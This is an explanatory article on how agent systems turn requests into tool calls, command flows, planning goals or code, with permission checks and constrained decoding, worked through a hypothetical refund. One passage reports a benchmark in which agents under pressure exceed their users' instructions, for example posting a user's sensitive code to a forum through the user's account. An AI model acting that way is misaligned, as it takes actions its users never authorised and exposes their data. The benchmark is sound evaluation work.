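# How language models turn user requests into structured actions in agent systems

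## What happens between a request and an action

An agent system is software that takes a request in ordinary language and carries it out through other programs, for example by moving a meeting or paying a refund. Its central part is a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model produces only text. Changing a shop's order database, for example, requires another program to read the model's output and act on it. Ordinary programs cannot act on loose prose, so the model turns the request into a structured action, which is an instruction in a fixed format that a program can check and execute. This step is called translation. The usual structured action is a tool call, which names one function and gives values for its arguments. An agent is a language model joined to the software that lets it act, usually over several steps.

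In a hypothetical case, a support worker at a shop types "refund Dana for the broken lamp". Dana has two lamp orders, number 4417 for $80 and number 4471 for $620. The shop allows refunds below $500 without a supervisor. The broken lamp is the $620 one, but the worker's request doesn't specify which order it refers to.

### The parts and their order

Work starts before the worker types anything. A developer writes a set of tool definitions, each with a name, a description in plain language and a schema, the machine-readable description of the fields and value types that a call may contain. Suppose the shop has two tools: `find_orders`, which takes a customer's name, and `refund_order`, which takes an order number and refunds that order in full. Between the model and these tools stands the runtime, the ordinary software that shows the model the tools, receives its calls and runs them. The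 refund then goes like this:

1. The worker types the request, and the runtime sends it to the model along with the tool definitions.
2. The model writes a call to `find_orders` with the name Dana.
3. The runtime checks the call against the schema and the shop's rules, runs it, and adds the result to the conversation: two lamp orders, with their numbers and prices.
4. The model writes a second call, to `refund_order`, with one of the two order numbers in it.
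5. The runtime makes the permission decision, which settles whether this action may run for this worker in these circumstances. It looks up the price of the order. Below $500 the call goes ahead; otherwise it waits for a supervisor.
6. The payment service executes the refund.
7. The runtime returns the outcome to the model, which writes either a further call or a closing message to the worker.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, explains that the model never runs anything itself. It receives a tool's schema and later the result, but never the tool's code. The application runs the tool and returns the result, repeating this for as long as the model's responses end in a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the corresponding guide for the GPT models, describes much the same loop in five steps. It adds that the tool definitions reach the model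 as text in its instructions, where they take up space, and that the customer pays for them like any other input.

Some tools, such as web search, can run on the model vendor's own servers, and a check in step 5 usually can't stop those calls. Anthropic notes that such a call has usually finished by the time the application receives the response, though the shop's runtime can still read what happened.

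For tools that run on the application's side, the check can have several layers. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, describes a series of checks that starts with hooks, which are pieces of the developer's own code that can refuse a call. Even if a hook approves a call, the rules that deny calls or require asking the user still apply. Work can also continue after a refusal. When a user of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, turns down a call and adds a comment, the software passes the comment to the model as the reason, and the model carries on from there. If the shop's runtime worked this way, a supervisor could refuse a call with the comment "send her a new one instead," and the model could use that comment to make its next call.

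*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of the field, adds a further point of control, the final authorization by the service that does the work. Zhu and Cai separate this from the model's proposed action and from the policy decision of the runtime, which they call the harness. The payment service can still reject a refund that the runtime let through, for instance because the worker's account isn't allowed to issue one. They treat the model, the harness, the environment and the delegating user as one configured system. A test score therefore seldom reflects the model alone, because different commands or feedback can change the outcome while the model stays the same.

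### Four questions about one refund

People easily confuse four questions about the call in step 4: what the user wants, which action expresses it, whether the rules permit that action, and whether taking it is wise.

The worker wants to refund Dana for the broken lamp, which is order 4471. Refunding order 4417 would also be a valid action, meaning one that fits its schema, but only refunding 4471 would be a faithful action, meaning one that does what the user meant. The shop's rules permit the wrong refund because order 4417 cost $80, but require a supervisor for the right one because order 4471 cost $620.

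A permission check that worked perfectly would therefore let the mistaken action run immediately and delay the correct one. The supervisor is the one person who might have noticed a mix-up between two lamps, but she reviews only refunds of $500 or more. Because the model picked the cheaper order, she doesn't see the case.

Even when the user's wish is clear, there may be no action that expresses it. If order 4471 had included a table that arrived intact, the worker's wish would be just as clear, but no available call would express it because `refund_order` refunds whole orders. An action can also be faithful and permitted but unwise. If the supervisor approves the $620 refund when Dana's bank has already reversed the charge, the shop pays twice.

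Whether an agent completes a task and whether it stays within the user's instruction can be measured separately. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 test tasks built from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding what their users had asked for. Each task has an instruction, a list of what counts as finishing it, and a separate list of actions that fall outside the instruction. The test environment leaves those outside actions technically possible, because being able to delete a file is not the same as having permission to delete it. In one case, the user asks for a diagnosis of a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent exceeds the instruction by posting the user's sensitive code there through the user's account, then completes the task by reporting the correct fix.

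Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents overstepped in 19.2%. On matched tasks, they did so at similar rates whether overstepping did direct harm (17.9%) or none (20.8%). The 19.2% is not a failure rate for deployed systems, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately put pressure on the agents and removed any outside check to observe the models' own restraint. They also define permission more narrowly than the shop does, counting only what the user granted in words. In Dana's case, the worker has asked for the refund of 4471, but the employer's rule still reserves it for a supervisor.

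The questions also differ in what information they require. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of deleting all temporary files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the user's project is laid out and how the user works, which no list of forbidden commands can capture. The same paper argues that users cannot write down every permission in advance because nobody can foresee every action an agent may need. The $500 threshold is much easier to check. A policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules to a proposed action, can do so from the price and the worker's role, but it cannot determine which lamp broke.

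### From semantic parsing to tool calling

For decades, researchers worked on translating sentences into logical forms, which are in effect small programs, under the name of semantic parsing. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) starts its history of the field in the 1960s. Early systems included LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks from a database, and SHRDLU, which moved blocks around a toy world in response to typed commands. Both used hand-written rules and no learned model, and such rules proved hard to extend beyond a narrow subject.

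Later parsers learned from examples, and the model's job was to rank. Liang works through the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" A deliberately crude grammar produces two candidate programs. One is max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), which gives 7. The other has min in place of max, because the grammar also allows "largest" to mean the smallest, and it gives 2. The model adds up a weight for each grammar rule that a candidate uses and turns the totals into probabilities. If training has put a weight of +1 on the right reading of "largest", −1 on the wrong one and 0 on everything else, the correct program gets

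e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.88.

Both candidates are valid, so this example is a small version of the problem with Dana's two orders. It also shows the split between translation and execution. Liang points out that one can understand the question without computing the answer, and that a request to cancel tomorrow's late meetings would become a call to a calendar's API (application programming interface, the set of commands a program offers to other programs).

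Voice assistants brought a simpler version of this to a mass market. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that outside developers used to add abilities to Amazon's Alexa. Developers had added more than 25,000 by November 2017. For each ability, a developer listed the intents a user might have, the slots to fill for each intent, and some sample sentences. Alexa turned speech into text, chose an intent, filled the slots and sent the result to the developer's web service. Kumar and colleagues compare this to an API call, with the intent as the function and the slots as its parameters. They kept the format simple so that Amazon could replace the underlying models without affecting developers.

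The model now classified the request and filled in blanks. For Dana, such a system might have produced a refund intent with "Dana" in one slot and "broken lamp" in another. The developer's code would have had to find the order.

*Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (Shin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced general language models to this task. GPT-3 had been trained mostly on ordinary prose, with little of the specialised program notation that parsers use, so the researchers had it write English instead. A developer first wrote a grammar that paired each permissible program with a stilted English sentence. The model then received up to 20 worked examples similar to the user's request, followed by the request itself, which it paraphrased into one of those sentences. For example, "Which January 2nd meetings is Alice attending" became "meeting whose date is jan 2 and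 whose attendee is alice". As the model wrote, the software blocked every next word fragment that the grammar did not allow (constrained decoding). It then converted the finished sentence to a program mechanically.

On calendar questions, with 200 examples to draw on, the full method, in which the model writes English constrained by a grammar, was right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 68% when the model wrote program notation directly under the same kind of constraint, and also when it wrote English without the constraint. It was 50% when the model wrote program notation without the constraint. Most of the unconstrained runs also used a simpler search procedure, so the grammar may not account for the whole gap. On SMCalFlow, a harder set of requests to an assistant, the method was right only about a third of the time, compared with 73% for a parser trained on more than 130,000 examples.

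A grammar can ensure that a query is well formed without ensuring that it matches the request. In one error that Shin and colleagues report, GPT-3 was constrained by a program grammar and asked for meetings that Alice is not attending. It produced a well-formed query for meetings that she is attending.

Shin and colleagues also note that older speech systems used grammars on the assumption that users knew exactly how to phrase a command. Their own method let users speak freely and restricted the model's output instead. Shin and Van Durme (2021), in *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code*, repeated the calendar test with Codex, a model also trained on program code. It scored 86% whether it wrote the program directly or went through English first, so the English step gave no advantage. With the same search procedure, the constraint still raised the accuracy of direct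 program writing from 80% to 86%, or six more correct answers on a sample of 100 questions.

All of these systems treated every request as one that called for a program. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, instead trained a model to decide whether and when to call a calculator, a search engine or a calendar, what arguments to pass, and how to use the result. In June of that year, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced the same ability in its general-purpose models. Developers could describe the functions in a schema and send it with the request, without writing a grammar or training a parser. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model turns "Who are my top ten customers this month?" into a call with a start date, an end date and a limit. OpenAI also advised developers to have users confirm actions with real-world effects, such as purchases.

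Tool calling is now standard in commercial APIs and underlies most agent frameworks, according to *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (Rezagholizadeh and Samiee, 2026). Researchers have changed what they test accordingly. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the shift from checking whether a single call is correct to checking whether a whole task succeeds.

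The model now chooses whether to act, which tool to use and what values to give it, and it chooses again once it has the result. In Dana's case, the model picks the order number, whereas an Alexa developer would have written code to look it up. Developers can move that choice back into code, and OpenAI advises doing so when the application already knows the value. In its example, if the user has already selected an order from a menu, the refund function should have no order field, and the code should supply the number. If the worker had opened order 4471 on the screen before typing, the model would not have had to choose between the lamps.

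## Choosing the form in which actions are written

Before any request arrives, a developer has to choose the format in which the model will write actions. The format determines how many of the choices in Dana's refund the model makes and how many are left to code written and tested beforehand. Five formats are common: an intent with slots, a typed tool call, a command in a small purpose-built language, a formal goal for a planning program, and program code.

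### Dana's refund in five formats

In the intent-and-slot format that Alexa used, the worker's request looks like this:

```
intent:   refund_item
customer: "Dana"
item:     "broken lamp"
```

The weak point of this format is its fixed list of intents. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems from the perspective of Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots. Developers lose track of the list once it reaches several hundred entries, and customers tend to describe situations instead of naming tasks. For example, "I lost my wallet" could mean the customer needs to block a card or replace one.

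The tool call for the right lamp is:

```json
{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_number": 4471}}
```

The schema defines the types in a call, and some software enforces it while the model is still writing. But the schema leaves much unspecified. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a support-ticket tool whose schema requires the due date to be text. Both "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" satisfy the schema, but the ticket system may accept only one of them. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%. Sample calls would do little to help in Dana's case, because 4417 and 4471 have the same format.

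In a command language like Rasa's, the model names a process and passes on what the worker said:

```
StartFlow(refund_order)
SetSlot(customer, "Dana")
SetSlot(item, "broken lamp")
```

The developer's process looks up the orders. If the developer included a step for handling two matches, the process asks the worker which lamp broke.

A planning goal describes how things should be at the end and contains no steps:

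```
(:goal (refunded order-4471))
```

A separate program, the planner, works out the steps. Suppose the shop's description of the refund action requires a supervisor's approval when the price is $500 or more. The planner will then put the approval before any such refund, even if the model never mentioned approval.

The last format is a script:

```python
orders = find_orders("Dana")
lamps = [o for o in orders if o["item"] == "lamp"]
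refund_order(lamps[0]["number"])
```

This script refunds the first lamp in the list, a rule the model wrote before the lookup had run. With separate tool calls, the model would have had both orders in its context before choosing one.

| Format | What it can express | What a program can check before anything runs | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and slots | One task from a fixed list | The label and the slot types | The task and the slot values |
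| Tool call | One use of one available tool | Argument types, and any rule about this call's values | The tool, its values, and the next call after each result |
| Command language | Starting, correcting, cancelling and combining tasks that a developer wrote | Whether the task and slots exist, and the value types | The commands and the slot values |
| Planning goal | Any end state that the planner's vocabulary covers | The syntax, the objects named, and the whole plan | What counts as finished |
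| Program code | Any combination of tools, with loops and conditions | The syntax and, in part, which tools the code uses | Tools, values, order, and what to do with results it has not read |

### Commands that drive fixed business logic

In Rasa's system, a developer describes each task as a flow, which is a list of steps. The smallest flow for sending money collects the recipient, collects the amount, and starts the transfer. Longer flows add branches, such as one that checks the balance. A flow doesn't describe how customers might word their messages.

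The model can issue only seven commands. Besides starting a flow and setting a slot, it can cancel a flow, mark a message as small talk, request an answer from a knowledge base, hand over to a person, or ask the customer to choose between named flows. For each message, the model reads the conversation so far, the flows, and the slots still open, and usually writes one to three commands. Ordinary code validates the commands, updates its record of the conversation, and runs the current flow until it needs more input from the customer. Because the model reads this context, it can fill slots from answers that a classifier would fail to interpret. For example, when a customer answers "sadly" to a question about travelling in economy class, the model sets the corresponding slot to true.

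In one of the test conversations, a customer asks to transfer $100 to John. When the system asks for confirmation, the customer writes, "Ah, scratch that, I meant $110." The flow was waiting for a yes or a no, but the model only needs to set the amount to 110. The developer of the transfer flow wrote nothing about corrections, so a ready-made repair routine acknowledges the change. The flow then asks for confirmation of the new amount and makes the transfer once the customer agrees.

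Digressions work similarly. "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" becomes two commands, one to set the transfer amount and one to start the balance check. The software keeps active flows in a stack, so it puts the balance check on top, finishes it, and returns to the transfer.

The model can add flows and set slots, but it has no command that rewrites a flow's steps. Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that a malicious user cannot get the model to override the business logic. That seems right for the steps but not for the slot values. If the model puts the wrong person in the recipient slot, the flow will send that person the money unless the customer notices the mistake at the confirmation.

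To compare commands with intents, Rasa's staff built the same assistant for a travel-rewards bank account twice and ran 71 scripted conversations through each version. The command version, using GPT-4, passed 95.8% of them and the intent version passed 47.9%. The command version also needed fewer lines of code and data (1,169 against 1,713). The staff used the test conversations as a guide and put similar effort into both versions, so the intent version might have passed more tests with further work. The tests varied what customers did but not how they worded it. They therefore support the claim that commands make corrections and digressions easier to handle, but provide little evidence about unusual phrasing. The paper suggests testing that by running the two versions side by side with real users.

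Stanford Genie's *Understanding Agent Policy in Genie Framework* describes a related design in which the model updates a record of the conversation and a rule-based program picks the system's next move. The five possible moves are to report a result, ask for a missing detail, confirm a value, propose a task, or give a fixed message. The project reports that users reached their goal 82.8% of the time, which is 61 percentage points higher than with GPT-4 without such a program.

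### Goals handed to a planner

Rasa's developers write the steps of every task themselves. A planner can find them instead, provided someone has described the available actions precisely enough. Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, give the standard definition. A planning problem consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the state following each action, a starting state s₀, and a set of goal states G. The planner looks for actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ such that

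sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) for every i, and sₙ ∈ G.

The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the actions, each with its preconditions and effects. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The language model may need to write only the goal.

*Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with versions of GPT-3.5, in a world of coloured blocks and in a simulated household. When the instruction spelled out the result, the model got 98.7% of block goals and all 100 household goals right. But it was sensitive to changes in wording that a person would barely notice. When the instruction listed each stack in a single phrase, either "from bottom to top" or "from top to bottom", accuracy fell to 52% because the model got the order wrong in the top-to-bottom cases.

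Vague instructions gave mixed results. "Set the table for two persons" worked in all 20 trials, presumably because the model had learned from ordinary text what a table setting includes. "Clean up the kitchen" produced a goal with the right conditions in 90% of trials, but in only 35% did the goal also have no unnecessary conditions, which a planner would try to satisfy too. When several blocks shared a colour, accuracy was 14.5%. The model mostly chose suitable blocks but then stacked them wrongly, so this problem differs from that of Dana's two lamps, though it looks similar.

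Some goals were correct in form but not what a user would want. When asked to put one book next to another, the model tended to write a goal that moved both books, unless the instruction forbade moving the second. When asked to put two oranges on a table in a world without oranges, it invented two.

Three years later, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, ran a comparison that gave the model a way to decline. Employees of a company that tests video games wrote 90 goals in everyday language, and half of them were impossible to express in the domain provided. The instructions told the model to answer those with "Goal cannot be expressed" and a short reason. One valid goal in the instructions required that a player had built a certain tank and still held at least 1,000 resources:

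```
(:goal (and (made p1 pulse_tank_type)
            (<= 1000 (resources p1))))
```

Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025, answered correctly between 92% and 96% of the time. Only one of the 540 answers had invalid syntax. The most common error, made 18 times across the six models, was writing a goal when the domain could not express one. The models made the opposite error, refusing a goal that the domain could express, 9 times. Writing impossible goals was much more common before the researchers added examples to the instructions of why a goal might be inexpressible.

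The tasks differ too much from the 2023 ones to measure progress, but the type of error that remains still matters. A syntax error stops the planner, but the planner will try to plan for a goal the model invented. If Dana's order had included the intact table, a model that failed to decline might write a goal to refund the whole order, and the planner would find a valid way to do it.

A goal also leaves out conditions that should hold along the way. "Refund the lamp, but only after she has sent it back" restricts the order of events, but a plain PDDL goal describes only the final state. *CaStL* (Guo, Kingston and Kavraki, 2024) used GPT-4o to split such requests into a goal and a set of constraints, for example that a robot may enter the backyard only after visiting every other room. PDDL has had a notation for constraints since version 3.0, but few planners support it well and little of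 it appears in models' training data. The system therefore had the model write the constraints in Python, which worked better than a fixed format in JSON, the notation most tool calls use. In one simulated house, with both ordering rules and prohibitions, the method succeeded in 8 of 11 trials, compared with 3 of 11 for a method that broke the task into subgoals.

Aghzal and colleagues argue that language models plan poorly on their own and should work with traditional planners. In Xie and colleagues' preliminary trials, GPT-3.5 failed most tasks when it had to produce the plan itself. Both papers concern older models, and a current model may well manage a five-step refund without a planner. The planner's more lasting advantage is that every step meets its stated conditions if the domain file is correct, and a person can read the whole plan before the first step runs.

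However, an expert has to write and maintain the domain file, which is worthwhile when one file serves hundreds of goals, as it does in game testing. Classical planners also assume that nothing else changes and that every action has a predictable result, so if a supervisor refuses an approval, the planner has to make a new plan. According to *TESS* (2026), a paper on planning for agents in simulated physical environments, most methods of this kind still work poorly with large numbers of objects.

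### Program code

Code needs no domain file and no list of flows, and it has become popular with developers whose agents use many tools. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the early case for it in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. In a single action, a script can store an intermediate value, repeat a step for every item in a list, and branch on a result. On 82 tasks that required several tools, the best model of the time, a version of GPT-4, solved 74% with Python and 52% with JSON calls, and it needed about two fewer turns on average with Python. Open models solved few of the tasks in any format, and the best of them did slightly better with JSON.

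In *Code Mode*, a post from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai suggest that training explains part of code's advantage, because models have read an enormous amount of real code but only a small set of contrived tool calls.

Anthropic illustrates the saving with the example of finding which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget. With separate calls, the model requests each person's expenses and must process more than 2,000 expense lines to add them up. With a script, a loop fetches and adds the expenses, and the model reads only the two or three names at the end. This eliminates at least 19 runs of the model. On complex research tasks, the company measured a 37% drop in tokens, the word fragments that vendors bill by.

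Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* that the benefit of code over JSON depends on the model. They gave 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same 309 requests in both formats. Eleven did at least as well with code, and two of the newest OpenAI models gained more than 10 points. The averages were still almost equal, 78.6% for JSON and 77.0% for code, because the other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost between 20 and 27 points by writing line breaks in a form that Python rejects. Code did best on very large batches. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in batches of up to 70 but failed completely at 100, where its scripts were still complete.

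The tools in that test only repeated the arguments they received, so the test measured whether models could write the right calls, not whether they could use the results. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) examines how models use results, testing three open-weight models in a simulated company with 42 tools that returned data. Scripts used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than separate calls. The success rate rose from 86% to 99% for one model and from 36% to 56% for another, while the third improved too little to rule out chance.

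Rai then removed the notes describing what each tool returns. Success with scripts fell from 89% to 66% for one model and from 56% to 16% for another, and both did worse than they had with separate calls. The strongest model's success rate hardly changed. A model that makes one call at a time can read each result before deciding what to do with it, but a model writing a script has to name the result's fields in advance. In Dana's case, it needs to know that each order has a field called "number".

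For agents that write software, the format seems to matter less. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Patel et al., 2026) reports that limiting agents to acting only through code changed their pass rates by less than three points.

Code's flexibility makes it useful but also hard to check. The runtime can fully check a single refund call because it has the order number and can look up the price. But a script that refunds every order meeting some condition doesn't show which orders those are until it runs. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for all others whether they will ever stop, and it follows that no checker can work out, for every possible script, which calls it will make. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, note that limits once set by schemas move into code that the model writes.

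The runtime can still inspect each call as the script makes it, and some systems restrict the language and track where each value came from. But if the runtime refuses the seventh refund in a loop, the script has already issued the first six.

Cloudflare's product documentation, *Codemode*, describes running generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access by default. The code can reach tools only through the surrounding application. The product cannot pause a script for a person's approval, so scripts cannot use any tool that requires approval. If the shop marked `refund_order` as needing approval, the model would have to issue the refund as an ordinary tool call. Cloudflare also recommends ordinary calls for simple jobs that need only one tool.

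### Products that mix fixed steps with model reasoning

A developer can combine formats in one system. Salesforce has offered a mixed design in Agentforce since February 2026. In the previous version, the model made every decision, and the company found that identical requests could take different routes, which made audits difficult. Even simple exchanges needed at least three runs of the model.

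Developers now write agents in a language called Agent Script, which has two kinds of instructions. Logic instructions run as code, and prompt instructions call the model. The company's guide gives the example of an agent that handles bank transfers. The agent collects two account numbers and an amount, and code checks that all three are present, that the amount is within the limit and that the balance covers it. The platform leaves the transfer action off the model's list of tools until every check has passed. If a check fails, the model handles the conversation, for instance by offering to send a smaller sum.

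The shop could hide `refund_order` from the model until code had narrowed Dana's request to exactly one order. Because Dana has two lamp orders on file, the model would have no refund function to call and would have to ask which order Dana meant.

According to the guide, if the model sets the variable that makes an action available, that restriction is no more reliable than the model. When an action shows its output directly to the user, the platform skips any code scheduled to run after the model's turn, so Salesforce advises placing essential checks at the start of the next stage. The values can also be wrong, as in Rasa's system. The checks catch a missing account number, but a valid number for the wrong account can pass them all.

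### A procedure for choosing

Researchers have mostly compared these formats two or three at a time, so choosing among all five is partly a matter of judgement. The questions below are ordered so that the restrictive formats come first where mistakes would be serious.

1. **How varied are the requests?** Collect real ones and sort them by the task they need. If they fall into a stable list of tasks, use commands with fixed flows, or plain intents if customers seldom correct themselves or change the subject. If people combine tools in ways nobody can list, use tool calls. Consider a planner when the actions are stable but the goals and the order of steps keep changing, and someone can maintain the domain file. Consider code when a request involves many items or large intermediate results.
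2. **What would the worst mistaken action cost?** Ask this for each tool separately. Scripts suit tools that only read data or that can safely run twice, and Anthropic gives similar advice. Tools that move money, delete records or contact outsiders should stay as single calls that the runtime can stop, or as the last step of a fixed flow.
3. **Who will need to reconstruct what happened?** A log of tool calls records what the agent did on one occasion. If an auditor must also see that every case went through the same steps, those steps belong in a flow or in logic instructions. Salesforce draws the line in much the same place, and leaves to the model open-ended support, low-stakes questions and processes that are still changing.
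4. **Does the intended model handle the format?** Run a sample of the collected requests in the chosen format and in plain tool calls. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24 points when it switched to code in the same test in which a newer OpenAI model gained 11.

The support desk at Dana's shop probably has a short list of tasks, and a wrong refund costs up to several hundred dollars. Refunds would go through a fixed flow that prompts the worker to choose an order whenever it finds more than one. A script without access to the refund tool could handle questions such as which customers returned lamps last month.

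## Making the model produce a well-formed action

A missing bracket or an invented name can stop an action in any format. Developers guard against such errors by using models that vendors have trained to write calls, and they can also have software block invalid text as the model writes.

### How a tool call comes out of a model

A model generates a tool call the same way it generates prose, one token at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software running the model picks a token, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text.

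Rezagholizadeh and Samiee document the whole process for FunctionGemma, a Google model with 270 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Before the user's request, the software inserts a message with the date, the time and a declaration of each tool. Reserved marker tokens separate these declarations and the model's calls from ordinary text. The tool list takes up several hundred tokens.

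To look up Dana's orders, such a model would write a marker that opens the call, then the name `find_orders`, the argument "Dana", and a closing marker. A short pattern-matching program finds the markers and extracts the name and argument for the runtime. If the model never writes an opening marker, the runtime treats the text as an ordinary reply, so whether the agent acts or talks can depend on the probability of a single token.

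Models learn this notation from examples. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee wanted FunctionGemma to handle 15 phone functions, such as sending a text message or setting the screen brightness. They had a stronger model write about 9,500 conversations containing the right calls. A program then dropped or repaired any conversation that named an unknown function, lacked a required argument or gave a value of the wrong type. Training adjusted the model to reduce

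L = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁),

where sₜ is the token at position t and the sum covers only the tokens of the model's reply. The model is thus graded on the calls it writes and not on reproducing the long tool list in front of them.

After training, the model named the right functions for 100% of test requests, up from 49%. Its calls matched the expected ones exactly in 76.5% of cases, up from 29.3%. The app could recover from all the remaining errors, which were typically omissions of a yes-or-no setting with a safe default.

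Training on some actions can also make a model worse at others. A version that Google had trained on about seven other phone actions got only 17.2% of the new requests right, less than the model without that training. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee suspect that the training made it too likely to write the calls it had learned, such as the one that opens the Wi-Fi settings, even though the new tools were declared in its prompt.

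They used no constrained decoding, so training alone can produce reliable notation for familiar tools. But it only makes malformed calls unlikely.

### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding makes malformed actions impossible, as long as the model finishes its output. The software first turns the schema into a grammar that it can follow one token at a time. The simplest kind is a finite automaton. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) defines this as a set of states with a starting state, some accepting states, and a rule for which state can follow the current one when a given token arrives. A text is valid if its tokens lead from the starting state to an accepting one.

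In a call to `refund_order`, for example, the automaton's state after `"order_number":` allows a digit but not a letter. After the first digit, it accepts another digit or the closing brace. Outlines, a common software library for this, uses finite automata. XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars, which can also match brackets nested to any depth.

Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, traced what happens next through the code of SGLang, a program for running open models. For each new token:

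1. The grammar software marks every token in the vocabulary as allowed or forbidden in the current state.
2. The model computes a score for every token, as it would without a grammar.
3. The software sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token, and moves to the next state.

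Let V be the set of tokens allowed after the text so far. The new probability of an allowed token s is

p_C(s) = p(s) / Z, where Z = Σ p(v) over all v in V,

and the probability of every other token is 0. Z is the share of probability that the model had already placed on allowed tokens.

Suppose the shop's refund tool had an amount field that must contain a number. The right amount is 620, but the model is leaning towards the wrong lamp. Treating each possible value as one token, the mask has this effect:

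| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| eighty | 0.40 | 0 |
| 620 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Z is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and dividing by it gives the last column. The right answer's probability rises by 10 percentage points, but the wrong one's rises by 30 and is still three times as high. If the software always picks the most probable token, the shop refunds $80 with or without the mask.

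A mask can also remove a correct answer that is in the wrong format. Suppose the correct refund is $620, and the model would write "$620" with probability 0.55 and "80" with probability 0.45. The schema doesn't allow a dollar sign, so the mask raises the probability of "80" to 1. Without the mask, a program could have stripped the dollar sign from "$620" and refunded the correct amount.

The mask slows generation somewhat. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a slowdown by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on a recent version of vLLM, another program for running open models. The prediction, based on older software, had been a factor of at least two.

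The procedure also assumes that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, and choices that are valid separately can be invalid together. In Dang and Ermon's example, a two-character number could be "1." or ".1", but a model that picks each character independently may choose the point for both positions and write "..". Their method instead uses the automaton to calculate probabilities for whole valid sequences.

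### Whether constraints make answers worse

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute over how constraints affect accuracy. It compared free text with several ways of getting structured output, including JSON mode, which ensures the output is valid JSON. JSON mode usually did worst on reasoning tasks, such as school maths problems. On classification tasks it did about as well as free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrowed the range of possible answers.

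At least one of the losses occurred because the model answered before reasoning. In a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response. When Tam and colleagues tried a newer OpenAI setting that enforces a complete schema, GPT-4o-mini scored 86% on this puzzle, compared with 83% in free text. On the maths problems, it still did slightly worse with the schema, at 92% against 95%.

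When a developer switches on a schema, the prompt usually starts asking for the format at the same time as the software starts enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately on maths, science and logic questions. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Some researchers have developed more elaborate sampling methods to correct the distortion from masking one token at a time, but these results suggest that such methods would recover little accuracy.

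Separating the reasoning from the formatting helped more. When the model first answered freely and then converted its answer to the required format in a second pass, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. When the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering, accuracy improved in 43 comparisons and fell in 11.

Three recent closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a specific format. But when an XML grammar enforced the format, one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59 points lower in maths because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." This did not happen with JSON, and Lee and colleagues think the model's training on structured output had concentrated on that format.

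Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, went further and proved that under certain conditions a mask cannot reduce accuracy. The prompt x and the model's reasoning R must be the same with and without the mask, and the right answer Y* must satisfy the constraint. Every token of Y* then passes the mask, so its probability becomes

P_C(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

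where Zₜ is the share of probability on allowed tokens at step t along the right answer. No Zₜ can exceed 1, so the probability of the right answer either rises or stays the same. It rises if, at any step, the mask removes a token that the model might have chosen. In the first refund example, this is the change from 0.15 to 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25.

The proof is sound, but under its scoring rule an answer is right only if it is in the required form. In the second refund example, "$620" is scored as wrong even before the mask is applied, so by this measure the mask does no harm. If "$620" would have been accepted, however, the mask turns a right answer into a wrong one. Much of the apparent conflict between experiments may come from this difference in scoring.

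Nguyen and colleagues also distinguish constraints by what they remove:

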